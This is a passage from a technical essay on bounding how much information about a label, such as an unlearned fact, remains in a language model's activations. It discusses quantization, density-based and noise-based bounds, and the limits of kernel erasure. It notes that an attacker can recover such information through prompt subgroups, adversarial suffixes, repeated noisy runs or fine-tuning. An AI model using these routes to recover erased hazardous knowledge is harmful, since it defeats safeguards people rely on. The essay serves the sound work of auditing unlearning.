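Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are not particularly tight, and they give a refined version that uses the observed frequencies. In one of their examples, the true information was 0.105 bits and the sample had 100,000 pairs. The basic interval extended to 0.256 bits and the refined one to 0.157, while the best possible interval would have ended at about 0.108.

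These bounds apply to the code, not to the activations it was rounded from. If the researcher rounds the activations for the audit but the model still runs on the originals, the result is only a lower bound on what the activations contain, as Stefani and colleagues note about rounding in general. To get an upper bound, the researcher has to replace the activations with the code in the running model.

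That makes the code very restrictive for a language model, because a code with 16 values carries at most 4 bits about the entire prompt. Giving each of 20 words its own 16-value code would preserve more, but the 20 codes together have about 10²⁴ possible values, so values would no longer repeat and the bound would be lost.

The approach is more practical when the representation serves a narrow purpose. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) use it in *FARE*, a fairness method for hiding a sensitive attribute from every later classifier. They restrict the encoder to a finite set of outputs, for example with a decision tree that gives everyone in the same leaf the same representation. A finite sample then gives a high-confidence upper bound on how unfair any classifier trained on those representations can be. The restriction discards the differences between people in the same leaf, including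 some that would help with legitimate predictions.

### Known densities

A researcher who knows the exact probability density of the activations for each label can bound every extractor without shrinking the representation. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities for labels 1 and 0. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_1}\left[\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\right)\right]$$

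The quantity in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so we can estimate its average by sampling from p₁ and bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 samples the margin is 0.012, regardless of the number of dimensions. If the sample average is 0.020, the distance is at most 0.032 at 95% confidence. With balanced labels, no extractor is then more than 51.6% accurate, and the activations carry at most 0.032 bits about the label.

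Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2022) built a method on this idea in *Fair Normalizing Flows*. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network whose effect on a probability density can be calculated exactly. A single invertible encoder can't hide anything, because an extractor could undo it, so they train one flow for each group and make the two output distributions overlap. The encoder therefore needs access to each person's group, and an unlearned model that hid an answer in the same way would need access to that answer.

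The guarantee also depends on the densities of the original inputs, which a researcher usually has to estimate. If each estimate is wrong by a total variation distance of 0.05, the true distance between the groups could be 0.10 greater than the calculated one, and an extractor could exceed the calculated accuracy bound by 5 percentage points. The researcher can't rule this out by checking the estimates against samples, because samples from a continuous distribution can't put an upper bound on that error without further assumptions.

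### Adding noise

Random noise makes nearby activation vectors hard to tell apart, so it blurs any hidden function that depends on tiny differences between them. Suppose every activation vector X has length at most C, and the model adds independent normal noise with variance σ² to each coordinate, which produces Z. Then

$$I(Y;Z)\;\le\;I(X;Z)\;\le\;\frac12\sum_j\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda_j}{\sigma^2}\right)\;\le\;\frac{C^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

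where the λ_j are the variances of the activations along their principal directions. The first inequality holds because Z depends on the label only through X. The second holds because, for given variances, a normal distribution conveys the most information through normal noise. The last uses ln(1 + t) ≤ t and the fact that the variances add up to at most C².

This bound covers every extractor and every label, and it requires no labelled data. But the noise has to be much larger than the activations. For C = 1 and a limit of 0.1 bits, σ has to be 2.69. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise vector then has a typical length of 172, while the activation vector has a length of at most 1. This makes the rest of the model useless, because the layer can't pass on more than 0.1 bits about anything.

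Even 0.1 bits of information allows up to 68.4% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label, since Fano's inequality only requires the error rate e to satisfy h(e) ≥ 0.9, where h is now in bits. An attacker who can run the model repeatedly with fresh noise can also average the results. The information from k runs can be as much as k × 0.1 bits, so after ten runs the bound no longer rules out anything.

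*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) reduces the noise by fitting it to the secret. The method treats the secret data as random, runs the algorithm repeatedly on fresh draws, and measures how much the output varies in each direction. It then adds more noise where the output varies more, and uses a bound on mutual information to limit an attacker's chance of recovering the secret. Drawing the secret at random avoids the objection about an extractor with the answer built in.

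For an invented birthday, the researcher would retrain the model many times with different dates. If the date moved the activations along only one direction, noise with 2.6 times the standard deviation of that movement would limit the information to 0.1 bits and leave the other 4,095 directions unchanged. But even a tiny movement along a direction without noise could reveal the birthday completely. Every direction that might depend on the date therefore needs some noise, and tailoring the noise this way takes many training runs.

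### The scope of an upper bound

Without changes of this kind, an upper bound applies only to the family of extractors for which it was derived. Kernel classifiers, which compare activation vectors using a fixed measure of similarity, are a natural next step after linear probes because they are linear in a larger set of features. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended linear erasure to these classifiers in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*. Their method prevented specific nonlinear classifiers from recovering a concept, but the protection did not transfer to other nonlinear classifiers. They describe complete erasure of a nonlinearly encoded concept as an open problem.

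For example, suppose three independent bits a, b and c are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, abc. Each bit and each product of two bits has the same mean for both labels. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe on all these features extracts no information about the label, so classifiers with a quadratic kernel fail. A cubic kernel adds the feature abc, which is the label itself.

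An upper bound also applies only to the activations it was computed for. Unlike a bound for linear probes, a bound against every extractor carries over to anything the model computes from those activations alone, including later layers, by the data processing inequality. But it has to cover all the word positions together. If the two bits of the exclusive-or example are at different positions, an upper bound of zero is correct for each position separately, even though the two bits together reveal the label.

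The distribution of prompts matters because V-information and mutual information are averages. If the activations reveal a yes-or-no label completely on 5% of prompts and not at all on the rest, the average can be as low as 0.05 bits. An auditor who certifies an upper bound of 0.05 bits therefore can't rule out such a group of prompts, and an attacker would look for that group. The activations could also reveal the label every time on prompts that the distribution leaves out, such as questions in another language or with an adversarial suffix, without affecting the bound.

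An upper bound also applies only to its own label, so a bound for the multiple-choice letters in *The WMDP Benchmark* wouldn't cover written answers. Separate upper bounds on two labels don't limit what the activations reveal about the pair. If two independent yes-or-no facts are each undetectable, their exclusive-or may still be readable, and someone who later learns one fact could work out the other.

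A bound on activations assumes that the weights stay frozen. Deeb and Roger's experiments showed that fine-tuning can bring back facts that the activations didn't reveal. A bound on the information in the weights would cover fine-tuning as well as every layer and prompt, because all of these start from the same weights, provided that any new training data are independent of the secret. Getting that bound would require adding noise to billions of weights while keeping the model useful.
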